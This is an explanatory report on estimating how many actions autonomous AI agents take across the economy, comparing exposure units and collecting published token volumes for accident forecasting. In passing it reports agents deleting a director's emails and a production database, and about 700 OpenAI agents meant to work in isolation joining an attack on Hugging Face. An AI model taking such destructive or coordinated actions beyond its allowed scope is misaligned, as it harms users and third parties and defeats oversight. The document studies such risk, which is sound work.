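# Estimating how many actions autonomous AI agents take across the economy each year

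## What has to be counted, and why nobody has the total

An AI agent is an AI system, today almost always a language model, that can use tools to take actions such as running code, looking up and changing records, sending messages or spending money. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of agent traffic by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and businesses are now also trying them in customer service, sales and finance. Nobody knows how many actions all these agents take in a year. The number matters most for estimating harm. An agent can delete the wrong data or pay the wrong person, and how often that happens across an economy depends on how often agents act and how reliably.

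### From instruction to stop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and its core is the same in other agents. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the full prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. One instruction can lead to hundreds of calls.

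For example, *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a refund in a simulated online shop. The customer has received two tablets, wants to return the more expensive one, and asks for the $989.70 to be refunded to a credit card. He doesn't remember his email address or the order number.

| Step | What the agent does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | Finds the account from the customer's name and postcode | Reads only |
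| Call 2 | Opens the customer's profile and payment methods | Reads only |
| Calls 3 to 6 | Opens each of the customer's four orders | Reads only |
| Message | Describes the refund and asks for a yes | No tool call |
| Rejected call | Tries to refund the credit card; a software check stops it, because the customer had paid with a gift card | None |
| Message | Explains the rule; the customer accepts the gift card | No tool call |
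| Call 7 | Files the return, with the refund to the gift card | Changes the order and commits the shop to pay |
| Message | Confirms the return | No tool call |

An action is one tool call, whether it reads or changes something, so this refund took seven actions, of which six were reads and one was a change. The rejected call does not count because it never ran. A log kept by the model's provider might well show eight, since the provider sees what the model requests but often can't see what happens to those requests.

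A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent's own workspace and is costly or impossible to undo. Call 7 qualifies because *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first version of this shop, lets the agent return or exchange a delivered order only once. The τ-bench rules define "consequential" more broadly, to include every cancellation, modification, return or exchange, all of which need the customer's explicit yes. Correcting a home address counts under those rules but normally would not under the stricter definition, because a second call can restore the old address.

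Estimates also depend on whether a share refers to tasks or to actions. Of the 114 retail tasks that Uddin and colleagues used, 104 (91%) need at least one change to the shop's records. In the refund above, one action in seven (14%) makes a change. Using the task share in place of the action share gives an answer more than six times too high.

A task is one piece of work, from instruction to stop, but its boundaries can be unclear. Bolin's unit is the turn, which ends whenever the model hands control back to the user. The refund takes three turns, though the customer wanted one thing. Someone may also tell an agent to clear a queue of a thousand refunds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by an organisation that tests AI systems, treats a task as a coherent unit that can't be trivially split, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour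 maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, the queue holds a thousand tasks. The refund's three turns together count as one task here.

Tokens are the pieces of text in which models read and write. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about three quarters of an English word, and counts as output the reasoning tokens that a model produces before its visible answer. Agents get through far more tokens than the length of their conversations suggests, because the program sends the entire history again at every round. If the first prompt has *P* tokens, each round adds *g* tokens, and the program queries the model *n* times, the input comes to

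*nP + g · n(n − 1) / 2*

For the refund, *n* is 11 if the agent makes one call at a time, counting seven calls that ran, one that did not, and three messages. Suppose the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each round adds 500. The input would then total 55,000 + 27,500 = 82,500 tokens, although the final prompt has only 10,000. The other 72,500 are text the model has already processed. Providers can store the results of that processing and reuse them at a small fraction of the cost. Tokens handled this way are called cached tokens. Ignoring the model's output, which is small, the refund would use about 11,800 tokens per action.

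Two further units measure time. An agent-hour is an hour of clock time during which one agent is running. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person would do in an hour. If the agent needs three minutes for the refund and a trained employee would need twelve, the task takes 0.05 agent-hours and amounts to 0.2 human-equivalent hours (again with invented figures). METR's task lengths are in human-equivalent hours. It reports that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions, so the length of a "two-hour task" is not a direct measure of how long the agent runs or how often it acts.

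### Why the total matters

The reason for wanting a total is a simple identity:

**expected accidents per year = exposure × accidents per unit of exposure**

Exposure is the amount of activity during which an accident could happen. If there is one serious accident per billion consequential actions, a billion such actions a year would lead to one accident a year on average, and a trillion would lead to a thousand, or nearly three a day. A safety engineer who knew the accident rate perfectly would still need to know the number of actions to estimate how many accidents to prepare for.

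The accident rate and the exposure have to use the same unit. If the rate is per task but the exposure is counted in actions, and every task is a refund that takes seven actions, the estimated number of accidents will be seven times too high.

An expected number of accidents is only an average. If accidents happen independently and average one a year, about 37% of years will pass without any. But independence is doubtful. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one widely used model reaches every agent built on it. For the same average, this clustering makes accident-free years more common and bad years worse. A run of accident-free years would therefore be weak evidence that the average is low.

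The accident count in the identity is also incomplete. Incident databases collect harms only once they become public, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, and the harms that become public are mostly dramatic. Its examples are an agent that deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director and a Replit coding agent that deleted a live production database. Companies find quieter failures internally and have reputational reasons not to disclose them.

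How much an analyst needs the total depends on where the accident rate comes from. Suppose the analyst divides last year's known accidents by last year's actions, then multiplies by next year's projected actions. If that projection is last year's volume multiplied by a growth ratio, any error in last year's volume cancels and only the growth ratio matters, though the forecast still omits unreported accidents. If the rate comes from laboratory tests instead, a tenfold error in the volume becomes a tenfold error in the expected number of accidents. For rare and severe accidents, the rate is more likely to come from tests than from past accidents, because there may be no recorded cases to extrapolate from.

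### The counting chain

One line leads from a quantity that some companies do report to the quantity that the identity needs:

**total tokens × agentic share ÷ tokens per action × consequential share = consequential actions per year**

The agentic share is the fraction of all tokens that agents consume, rather than chat, search summaries and other uses. Dividing the agents' tokens by the average number of tokens per action gives the number of actions, and multiplying by the consequential share excludes reads and easily reversed changes. The estimate counts actions because a single call usually does the damage, though tasks, tokens and agent-hours are each better units for some purposes.

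This example uses round, made-up numbers. If total usage is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens a year and agents consume half of them, agents consume 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 10,000 tokens per action, that is 50 billion actions a year. If one in a hundred is consequential, there are 500 million consequential actions a year, and a rate of one accident per billion consequential actions would mean about one accident every two years.

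The estimate is a product of four inputs, so their errors multiply. If each input is off by a factor of three and all the errors push the estimate in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 81. The inputs also have to describe the same traffic over the same period. An estimate that combines tokens per action from coding agents with the share of actions that are consequential from shop assistants doesn't describe any actual population of agents.

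### Why no total exists

Each model provider sees only its own traffic. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its study is that it has no data on agents built on other companies' models, which may behave differently. Even if every provider published its figures, adding them up would not be straightforward, because the field has no agreed definition of an agent. For example, one company may count a chatbot that runs a web search while another leaves it out.

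A provider often cannot tell which requests in its own traffic belong together, partly because of how the agent loop is designed. Codex sends the full history with each request and does not rely on OpenAI's servers to remember the conversation. Bolin explains that this is partly to support customers who do not want the company to retain their data. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, but it has no reliable way to link requests into sessions for agents that customers build on its models. This harms counts of tasks and agent-hours more than counts of actions, because a tool call is visible in a single request. However, Anthropic cannot determine whether the financial trades that Claude orders go through, or whether a given call belongs to real work or to a test.

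A large provider could probably count the tool calls its models request, but it decides whether to publish the count. Anthropic's post gives percentages from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, but not the total number of calls it sampled from. Companies generally disclose little about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of prominent agent products, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields. That is only indirect evidence about usage figures, but it gives little reason to expect companies to volunteer more. Regulators do not fill the gap either. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market, and periodic updates afterwards may still miss how agents behave in use.

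Some agents run on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to observe use. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a modified model back to its source, but these don't measure how many calls the model has made. The same work suggests watching comparable proprietary services for patterns of misuse. An analyst could use such services to estimate volumes too, but would have to assume that people who run their own models use them much as paying customers use hosted ones.

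Data on the tools agents use also gives only a partial picture. Stein examined 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software, and had download figures for the packages behind 42,498 of them. Those figures count installations, so an agent may never have called a downloaded tool, or may have called it a million times.

One worldwide figure in circulation is a forecast from the market research firm IDC. Its *Agent Adoption* (2025) projects more than a billion active agents by 2029, taking over 217 billion actions a day, or about 79 trillion a year. It also projects that these agents will consume 3.7 trillion "Tokens/Calls" a day, a unit that IDC's post does not define. If the unit is tokens, each action uses about 17, or some thirteen words, which is barely enough for one line of a customer's order, let alone the shop's rules.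 Either the unit is something else or IDC's "action" is much smaller than a tool call. Until IDC publishes its definitions, the 217 billion figure is of little use for checking other estimates.

That leaves estimation. Five routes rest on largely different data, so agreement between them would carry some weight:

- Token volumes start from what model providers report having processed and follow the chain down to actions.
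- Direct counts tally the calls, sessions or code changes that agents leave in the logs of particular platforms.
- Surveys ask companies what they spend on agents, and dividing that spending by the cost of one action gives a number of actions.
- Chip supply sets a ceiling, because the world's AI chips can process only so many tokens a year even if all of them do inference, which means running trained models, and none do training.
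- Labor forecasts start from the human-equivalent hours of work that agents may take over and convert those hours into tasks and then into actions.

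## Choosing the unit: actions, tasks, tokens or agent-hours

An accident forecast can use any unit, as long as the accident rate and the volume of activity are both measured in it. But the choice affects the forecast, because tasks, actions, tokens and agent-hours grow at different speeds. If agents take on three times as many tasks next year and each task needs twice as many actions, an analyst has to decide whether to say that exposure has tripled, measured in tasks, or risen sixfold, measured in actions. Insurers, road-safety agencies, aircraft makers and safety engineers have faced similar decisions and haven't all chosen the same way.

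### Four tests of a unit

Insurers set prices per unit of exposure, such as one car insured for one year, so a badly chosen unit costs them money. *Exposure Bases*, a paper for actuaries (the people who calculate insurance prices), distinguishes true exposure from working exposure. True exposure is the loss an insurer should expect, which can change at any moment. Working exposure is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as car-years or square feet. Insurers cannot measure true exposure directly, so they have to choose a working exposure as their unit.

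In their actuarial textbook, Werner and Modlin give three criteria for the stand-in. Expected loss should be directly proportional to it, it should be practical to obtain and verify, and the choice should take account of whatever unit the industry already uses. AI agents have no established unit, but the reasoning behind the last criterion still applies: a change of unit can make years of past records unusable, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) warns. With one more requirement, about recording accidents, this gives four tests for agents:

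- Harm rises in proportion to the unit. All else being equal, twice as many units should mean twice as many expected accidents.
- Someone can measure it cheaply, without relying on a party that gains from a wrong number.
- It means the same thing from one year to the next.
- Investigators can assign each accident to particular units, so that the accident count and the volume cover the same activity.

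The unit doesn't have to explain every difference in risk. Werner and Modlin point out that a $200,000 house has a higher expected loss than a $100,000 house, but not necessarily twice as high. Insurers therefore count house-years and adjust the price for the house's value. Similarly, an agent that can move money may have a higher accident rate per action than one that edits drafts, but actions can still be the unit for both.

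### What older fields count

The United States measures road deaths against distance driven. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, gives 36,640 deaths for the year and a rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving.

Car insurers usually measure exposure in car-years rather than miles. Werner and Modlin explain that a car-year is easy to verify, while drivers who report their own mileage have a reason to understate it. They expect that in-car devices that record distance may change this, and some long-haul trucking carriers already use miles. Tool-call logs record agents' actions in a similar way, but outsiders can rarely read them.

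Aviation has good data on both time and trips, so its choice of unit depends on where the risk lies. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents worldwide in 2025, against 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight-hours, or 1.09 accidents per million departures and 0.46 per million flight-hours. Boeing reports its rates per departure. Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing take up about 6% of the time on Boeing's model 1.5-hour flight but accounted for about 70% of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, while cruise takes up 57% of the time and accounted for 10%.

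A ten-hour flight has one take-off and one landing, just like a one-hour flight. Boeing's *2003 Statistical Summary* (2004) reports that accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight-hours, airplanes in service or passenger miles. The average flight has become longer over the past 20 years, so the accident rate per hour would have fallen somewhat even if take-offs and landings had stayed just as dangerous. An agent that reads documents for an hour and then makes one payment is like a long flight, because most of the risk is in a small part of the time.

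Boeing also ties each accident to a flight by requiring that it happen between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft. The total still depends on rules about what to include. The 36 accidents exclude Air India Flight 171 because the responsible international group still classified it as "unknown or undetermined" when Boeing published.

Safety engineers choose between two units based on how often a system has to act. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation* describes the rule in IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. For a system that rarely has to act, such as a valve that cuts off gas in an emergency, the standard uses the average probability of failure on demand. For a system that acts often or continuously, it uses dangerous failures per hour. Analog Devices, a chipmaker,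 puts the boundary at one demand a year.

The reason for the switch becomes clear from the definition of the per-demand measure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, write it as

*PFD*avg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ *PFD*(*t*) d*t*

where τ is the time between tests and *PFD*(*t*) is the probability that the system has already failed, unnoticed, by time *t*. Suppose a valve breaks on average once in a million hours and engineers test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The probability that it has broken climbs from zero to about 0.0088 over the year, so the average is about 0.0044. With one demand a year, the expected number of accidents is 0.0044. With 1,000 demands a year, the same multiplication gives 4.4 accidents, although the valve breaks only 0.0088 times a year. Nearly all of those 4.4 "accidents" are repeated demands on a valve that was already broken,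 and the first of them would have exposed the fault. Failures per hour count the breakage once.

The boundary still leaves room for judgement. IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, allows either measure when demands are frequent but the system doesn't act continuously, according to the Norwegian university NTNU and research institute SINTEF.

In insurance, a unit can suit one kind of loss better than another. American workers' compensation insurance, which employers buy to cover injured staff, uses payroll as its unit. The Casualty Actuarial Society prefers payroll to the number of employees because the benefits depend on average wages, so payroll and claims rise together. But medical bills don't depend on the patient's wages. Werner and Modlin describe strong pressure in the 1980s to switch to hours worked for the medical part of the cover, because companies with high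 union pay scales appeared to be paying too much. The industry kept payroll, largely because it feared a difficult transition, and adjusted its pricing formulas instead.

### How the four units score

| Unit | Does harm rise with it? | Who can measure it? | Is its meaning stable? | Can investigators assign accidents to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Yes, if one call does the damage | Model providers and the companies running agents | Moderately; tools can pack more into one call | Yes, if the log survives |
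| Task | Yes, while tasks stay the same length | Companies running agents; providers for their own products | Poorly; tasks get longer | Yes, usually easily |
| Token | Only loosely | Providers, very accurately | Poorly; it changes with context and reasoning | Hardly ever |
| Agent-hour | Yes, for hazards that exist whenever an agent is running | Companies running agents | Poorly; it changes with model speed | Sometimes |

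The main reason to count actions is that agents cause harm through them. An agent may reason about deleting a database, but the data is lost only when a tool call runs. Providers can also see actions in their customers' traffic. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from that traffic, so work with many steps, such as repeated file edits, contributes more calls to its data than work with few steps. This weighting is right for describing a typical action, but not for describing what a typical agent does.

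The weakness of actions as a unit is that a call has no fixed size. The refund in the previous section took seven calls, six of them look-ups. If the shop combined the look-ups into one tool, the count would drop to two without making anyone safer. An agent could also write a script that issues a thousand refunds and run it in a single call.

People tend to notice failures in whole tasks. A customer complains about a refund, not about one of the calls the agent made to process it. Laboratory tests also tend to score whole tasks, so accident rates from laboratories will often be per task. Developers can count sessions in their own products, which are close to tasks. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A session may contain several tasks, though, and the amount of work in a task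 is likely to grow as agents improve.

Tokens are the easiest unit to measure, because providers already meter them for billing. They are a proxy for actions, much as sales are a proxy for products in use when insurers price product liability. Werner and Modlin say that the number of products in use would track losses better, but companies know only how many they have sold. Sales work well for products that are used up quickly, such as a cup of coffee, but less well for a lawnmower, which may stay in use for years. The number of tokens per action can also change. If a new model reasons longer before each action and makes fewer mistakes as a result, exposure measured in tokens rises even though the risk falls.

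Agent-hours are a good unit for hazards that exist for as long as an agent is running. The longer an agent watches an inbox, for example, the more likely it is to receive a malicious email. Anthropic found agents monitoring email and checking the status of computer systems, jobs that are hard to divide into tasks because they have no natural end.

Agent-hours depend on how fast a model runs. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6's fast mode produces output 2.5 times faster than the regular version, so the same work takes fewer agent-hours. Agent-hours also differ from elapsed time when agents work in parallel, since six agents working side by side for ten minutes use one agent-hour. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic calls the length of a turn in Claude Code an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy.

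### One record, three forecasts

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 tasks in year one, and the company has two accidents. Each task takes 50 actions, 2.59 million tokens and half an agent-hour. In year two the company expects 3,000 tasks, each with 100 actions and 8.93 million tokens. Each task still takes half an agent-hour because the agents are faster. Tokens per task grow faster than actions because each round sends the history again. The token figures follow the formula in the previous section, with a first prompt of 15,000 tokens and 1,500 more each round.

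| Unit | Year one | Year two | Growth | Accident rate in year one | Forecast for year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 times | 1 per 500 | 6 |
| Agent-hours | 500 | 1,500 | 3 times | 1 per 250 | 6 |
| Actions | 50,000 | 300,000 | 6 times | 1 per 25,000 | 12 |
| Tokens | 2.59 billion | 26.79 billion | 10.3 times | 1 per 1.295 billion | about 21 |

All these forecasts use the same two accidents and the same business plan. They differ only in what the analyst assumes about longer tasks.

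Forecasting by tasks means assuming that the extra 50 actions add no risk, which could be true if accidents come from misunderstanding the instruction at the start. Forecasting by actions means assuming that every extra action is as risky as the average action in year one.

Forecasting by tokens requires the stronger assumption that risk grows in proportion to the amount of text the model processes. In a year-two task, the first call has 15,000 input tokens and the hundredth has 163,500, so the hundredth would have to be about eleven times as dangerous. Agents may well make more mistakes late in a long task, but an analyst would need evidence that the risk rises that much.

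The forecast by agent-hours matches the one by tasks only because the time per task stays the same. Forecasting by agent-hours implies that an agent acting 200 times an hour is no more dangerous per hour than one acting 100 times. For the same actions, the agent-hours forecast would be 12 if each year-two task took a full hour, and 3 if a faster model cut the time to a quarter of an hour.

An analyst doesn't have to pick one of these assumptions blindly. If the risk of a task grows as the number of its actions raised to a power *b*, the forecast for year two is

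**2 × 3 × 2^*b***

where 2 is the number of accidents in year one, 3 is the growth in tasks and 2^*b* is the effect of doubling their length. Setting *b* to 0 gives the forecast by tasks, and setting it to 1 gives the forecast by actions. The forecast by tokens corresponds to a *b* of about 1.8. Comparing accidents in short and long tasks within a single year gives an estimate of *b*. If tasks of 100 actions turn out to have 1.4 times as many accidents as tasks of 50, *b* is about 0.5 and the forecast is between 8 and 9.

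Two accidents are far too few for that comparison. Even if accidents are independent, a count of two is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true average of about 0.24 to 7.2 a year. The forecast by tasks therefore runs from less than one accident to about 22, a range that includes all the other forecasts. More years of data would narrow the range, but they would help with the choice of unit only if the company also recorded how long each task was, including the tasks that went well.

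If the analyst in this example mixes units by multiplying year one's rate per task by year two's actions, the forecast is 600 accidents. Multiplying the rate per action by the number of tasks gives 0.12. A wrong conversion is harder to spot than errors this large. Suppose the analyst has only the rate per task, 1 in 500, and divides it by year two's 100 actions per task. This gives 1 accident per 50,000 actions, or 6 accidents in 300,000 actions, which is the same as the forecast by tasks. To convert a rate correctly, the analyst has to use the number of actions per task from the period in which the accidents happened, here 50.

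### Why actions are not independent trials

Errors in a real task are not independent of each other. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account in its first call will look up the wrong orders and then refund the wrong person, and all these errors have one cause. A per-action error rate *p* therefore can't be turned into the probability that a task of *n* calls goes well by computing (1 − *p*)^*n*, which assumes that every call has the same probability of going wrong, regardless of the others.

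If 1,000 tasks of 100 actions each contain 100 faulty actions in total, the faults spoil about 95 tasks when they fall at random but only 10 when they come in runs of ten. The error rate is one in a thousand actions in both cases, yet the number of customers with a problem differs almost tenfold. The valve that breaks once and then fails a thousand demands is an extreme case. Dependence between actions can also reduce harm, since an agent may notice that a call has gone wrong and undo the damage in the next one.

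Separate agents can fail together too, because many run on the same model. Hardware engineers have long faced this problem, and their standard, IEC (2010), includes a method for quantifying common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components.

Suppose a company uses one agent to check another, and each misses a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error once in a million cases. If 5% of each agent's misses have a cause that affects both, they miss the same error about once in 20,000 cases, or about 50 times as often.

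The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that real agents can be far from independent. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation took part.

Accident statistics can count an event with several hundred participants as one accident or as several hundred. Boeing counted a collision that destroyed two airplanes as two hull losses, which makes sense when the denominator is the number of departures. For agents, counting each participant as a separate accident would make a single event look like evidence of a high and well-measured accident rate. It is safer to count one event and record its size separately.

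### Matching the unit to the accident

For accidents caused by a single destructive command, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong supplier, the best unit is the consequential action. Most actions carry little of this risk, since only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. The accident rate also has to be per consequential action, with the same definition of "consequential". If 0.8% of calls are consequential, multiplying that rate by a count of all tool calls would make the forecast more than 100 times too high.

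Some accidents build up over a whole task. An agent reconciling a company's accounts might misread a currency at the start and then enter a hundred wrong but plausible amounts. No single entry is the accident, and a rate per action would depend on how many entries the agent happened to make. For these accidents, the better unit is the task, with a separate accident rate for each range of task lengths. The forecast is the number of tasks in each range multiplied by that range's rate, summed over all the ranges. An increase in long tasks then raises the forecast without any assumption about how risk grows with each action.

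Estimating the risk of a fleet-wide fault, such as a faulty update to a widely used model, requires both the frequency of such faults and their size. Frequency depends on how many different models and updates are in service and for how long, because a thousand copies of one model do not give a thousand independent chances of a fault. Size depends on how much the agents do before someone stops them, which agent-hours help measure. If 10,000 agents each take 200 actions an hour and the company needs three hours to stop them, the fault covers 30,000 agent-hours and six million actions. Doubling the fleet would double the size of such a fault without making it more frequent. Splitting the original fleet equally between two unrelated models would halve the size of each fault but roughly double how often one happens.

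## Collecting the reported token volumes

Tokens are a loose measure of risk, but several companies and one government publish how many tokens AI models process, and nobody publishes a count of actions. The figures come from keynote speeches, earnings calls and official statistics, and are rates per minute, day, week or month. Converting them to a daily rate is simple, but it is harder to tell which figures overlap, what each includes, and whether two figures for the same country belong to the same series.

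### Who publishes what

Google has published token totals for all its products since 2024. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), reports in *I/O 2026* that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* adds monthly figures of 980 trillion for June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion for that October. Pichai says the total covers Google's "surfaces" but does not list them. They presumably include the AI summaries in Google Search, which have over 2.5 billion monthly users, so many of these tokens were probably processed for people who only typed a search.

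A second Google series covers only the company's model APIs, the interfaces that developers pay by the token to use so their software can call a model. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, gave about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026 and specified direct API use by customers, which leaves out Search and the Gemini chat app. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave about 22 billion a minute in July. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, compiles five quarters of results from Alphabet, Google's parent company, ending at nearly 32 billion a minute in October 2026. In May, the API traffic was about a quarter of Google's total, if the total includes it, as seems likely.

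OpenAI's figures are also for its API, so they presumably leave out ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute at its developer conference in October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) reported more than 15 billion on 31 March 2026. At the 2025 conference, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also recalled the volume at the first conference in 2023. He put it at 300 million tokens a minute according to a transcript on Coconote, but 200 million according to Willison (2025), *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*.

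China has official national totals. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025, 100 trillion at the end of that year and over 140 trillion by March 2026. The state broadcaster CGTN gives an earlier figure of 100 billion a day in early 2024 and adds figures for Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. Global Times (2026) gives about 500 trillion a day for June 2026, citing a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives the same number and describes it as aggregate model processing.

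OpenRouter is a company that routes developers' requests to models from many companies. Its users consumed 210 trillion tokens in the week of 2–8 November 2026, according to Global Times, which attributes 116 trillion of them to Chinese models and 14 trillion to American ones. That leaves 80 trillion, more than a third, unassigned to any country, so the total is safer to use than the national shares.

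| Series | Date | As reported | Trillions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 |
| | May 2025 | about 480 trillion a month | 16 |
| | June 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 32 |
| | October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 |
| | May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 105 |
| Google, customers' direct use of model APIs | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 |
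| | Early 2026 | over 10 billion a minute | 14 |
| | April 2026 | over 16 billion a minute | 23 |
| | May 2026 | about 19 billion a minute | 27 |
| | July 2026 | about 22 billion a minute | 32 |
| | October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 |
| OpenAI, API only | November 2023 | 200 or 300 million a minute | 0.3 or 0.4 |
| | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 9 |
| | March 2026 | over 15 billion a minute | 22 |
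| China, official national total | Early 2024 | 100 billion a day | 0.1 |
| | Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion a day | 1 |
| | End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 100 |
| | March 2026 | over 140 trillion a day | 140 |
| China, CAICT report | June 2026 | about 500 trillion a day | 500 |
| ByteDance, Doubao | May 2024 | about 100 billion a day | 0.1 |
| | March 2026 | over 120 trillion a day | 120 |
| OpenRouter, all routed requests | November 2026 | 210 trillion a week | 30 |

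### Growth rates from 4 to 160

To compare growth over periods of different lengths, an analyst can convert each increase to a yearly rate:

**growth per year = (later volume ÷ earlier volume)^(12 ÷ months between them)**

| Series | Period | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 to May 2025 | 49 times | 49 times |
| | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7 times | 6.7 times |
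| Google, model APIs | October 2025 to October 2026 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| OpenAI, API | November 2023 to October 2025 | 20 to 30 times | 4.8 to 5.9 times |
| | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.5 times | 6.7 times |
| ByteDance, Doubao | May 2024 to March 2026 | 1,200 times | 48 times |
| China, official | Start to end of 2025 | 100 times | 100 times |
| | December 2025 to March 2026 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
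| China, official then CAICT | March to June 2026 | 3.6 times | about 160 times |
| China, CAICT only | December 2025 to June 2026 | nearly 4 times | nearly 16 times |

Part of the spread comes from low starting points. Google's 49-fold increase in one year and Doubao's 1,200-fold increase both began when the products were new, and neither company could repeat that growth from its current volume.

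Product changes also cause sudden jumps. Google's total doubled between May and June 2025, then took until October to grow by another third. Its sevenfold growth therefore depends heavily on the jump from May to June. The total grew by a factor of 6.7 between May 2025 and May 2026, but the annual growth factor is 3.6 when measured from June 2025.

Extrapolating from short periods exaggerates annual growth. Pichai told the developer conference that Google's internal developer tools went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. If usage kept growing sixfold every two months, it would grow about 47,000-fold in a year. OpenRouter's volume rose by 8.25% in the week before 8 November. At that rate, it would grow 62-fold in a year.

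The developer APIs have the steadiest growth rates. Google's rounded quarterly figures rise by 38% to 60% each time, and OpenAI's API grew somewhat faster over an overlapping period. Both series count paying developers' traffic and exclude Search, so growth of about five- to sevenfold a year is a reasonable estimate for that kind of traffic up to early 2026. Google's growth over its latest full year was slightly lower.

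### Do the Chinese figures fit together?

China's total matters most because it is so large, but it is also the hardest to reconcile. The first problem is in the 2025 figures. CnTechPost gives an annual total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens, or an average of 58 trillion a day. The daily series rises from 1 trillion to 100 trillion over the year. Growth at a constant percentage rate would give an average of about 21 trillion a day and an annual total under 8 quadrillion. Even a straight-line increase would average only about 50 trillion a day. So either most of the rise came early in the year, which doesn't fit exponential growth, or the annual total covers more than the daily series.

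ByteDance's share is suspicious too. Doubao's 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 would be 86% of the national 140 trillion, leaving 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and every other Chinese provider. Xiaomi, which is not among the largest AI companies, was already above 1 trillion a day with its own model. Probably either the official total missed some traffic in March or ByteDance counted tokens that the statisticians left out, though ByteDance may really have had that large a share.

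The reported daily volume then jumps to 500 trillion tokens in June. CAICT puts June at nearly four times December 2025, which implies at least 125 trillion a day in December, but the official year-end figure is 100 trillion. If the two sources measured the same thing and CAICT's December figure is right, usage grew by about a tenth in the first quarter of 2026 and then more than tripled in the second.

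A change in coverage would explain this more easily. Global Times (2026) reports that in November 2026 a government-affiliated blue book still cited 140 trillion for March, a figure from the National Data Administration's monitoring. The administration had apparently not revised its March figure upwards, so the June figure may belong to a separate series with a wider scope. Neither TechNode nor Global Times explains how CAICT arrived at the June figure.

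Some of the increase is probably real, though. CGTN reports that coding agents can use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Starting from chat alone, if 9% of requests became agent tasks that use 30 times as many tokens, the total would be 3.6 times as large with no extra requests. A single product can also add a lot quickly. DeepSeek's agent platform, less than three months old, had a reported volume of 92 trillion tokens a day in early November.

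Growth is best estimated from a single source. CAICT's own comparison of December with June gives nearly 16-fold growth a year, a tenth of the rate from mixing the two series. An analyst estimating the level has to consider both 140 trillion and 500 trillion until someone publishes the definitions.

### What one token stands for

A reported total may or may not include cached tokens. For the refund in the online shop, a provider that counts all input would report 82,500 tokens, and one that leaves out cached tokens could report as few as 10,000. Two companies with identical traffic could therefore publish totals that differ eightfold. Providers can tell cached from uncached tokens, since OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a separate price for cached input. However, the announcements from Google and OpenAI give only a total.

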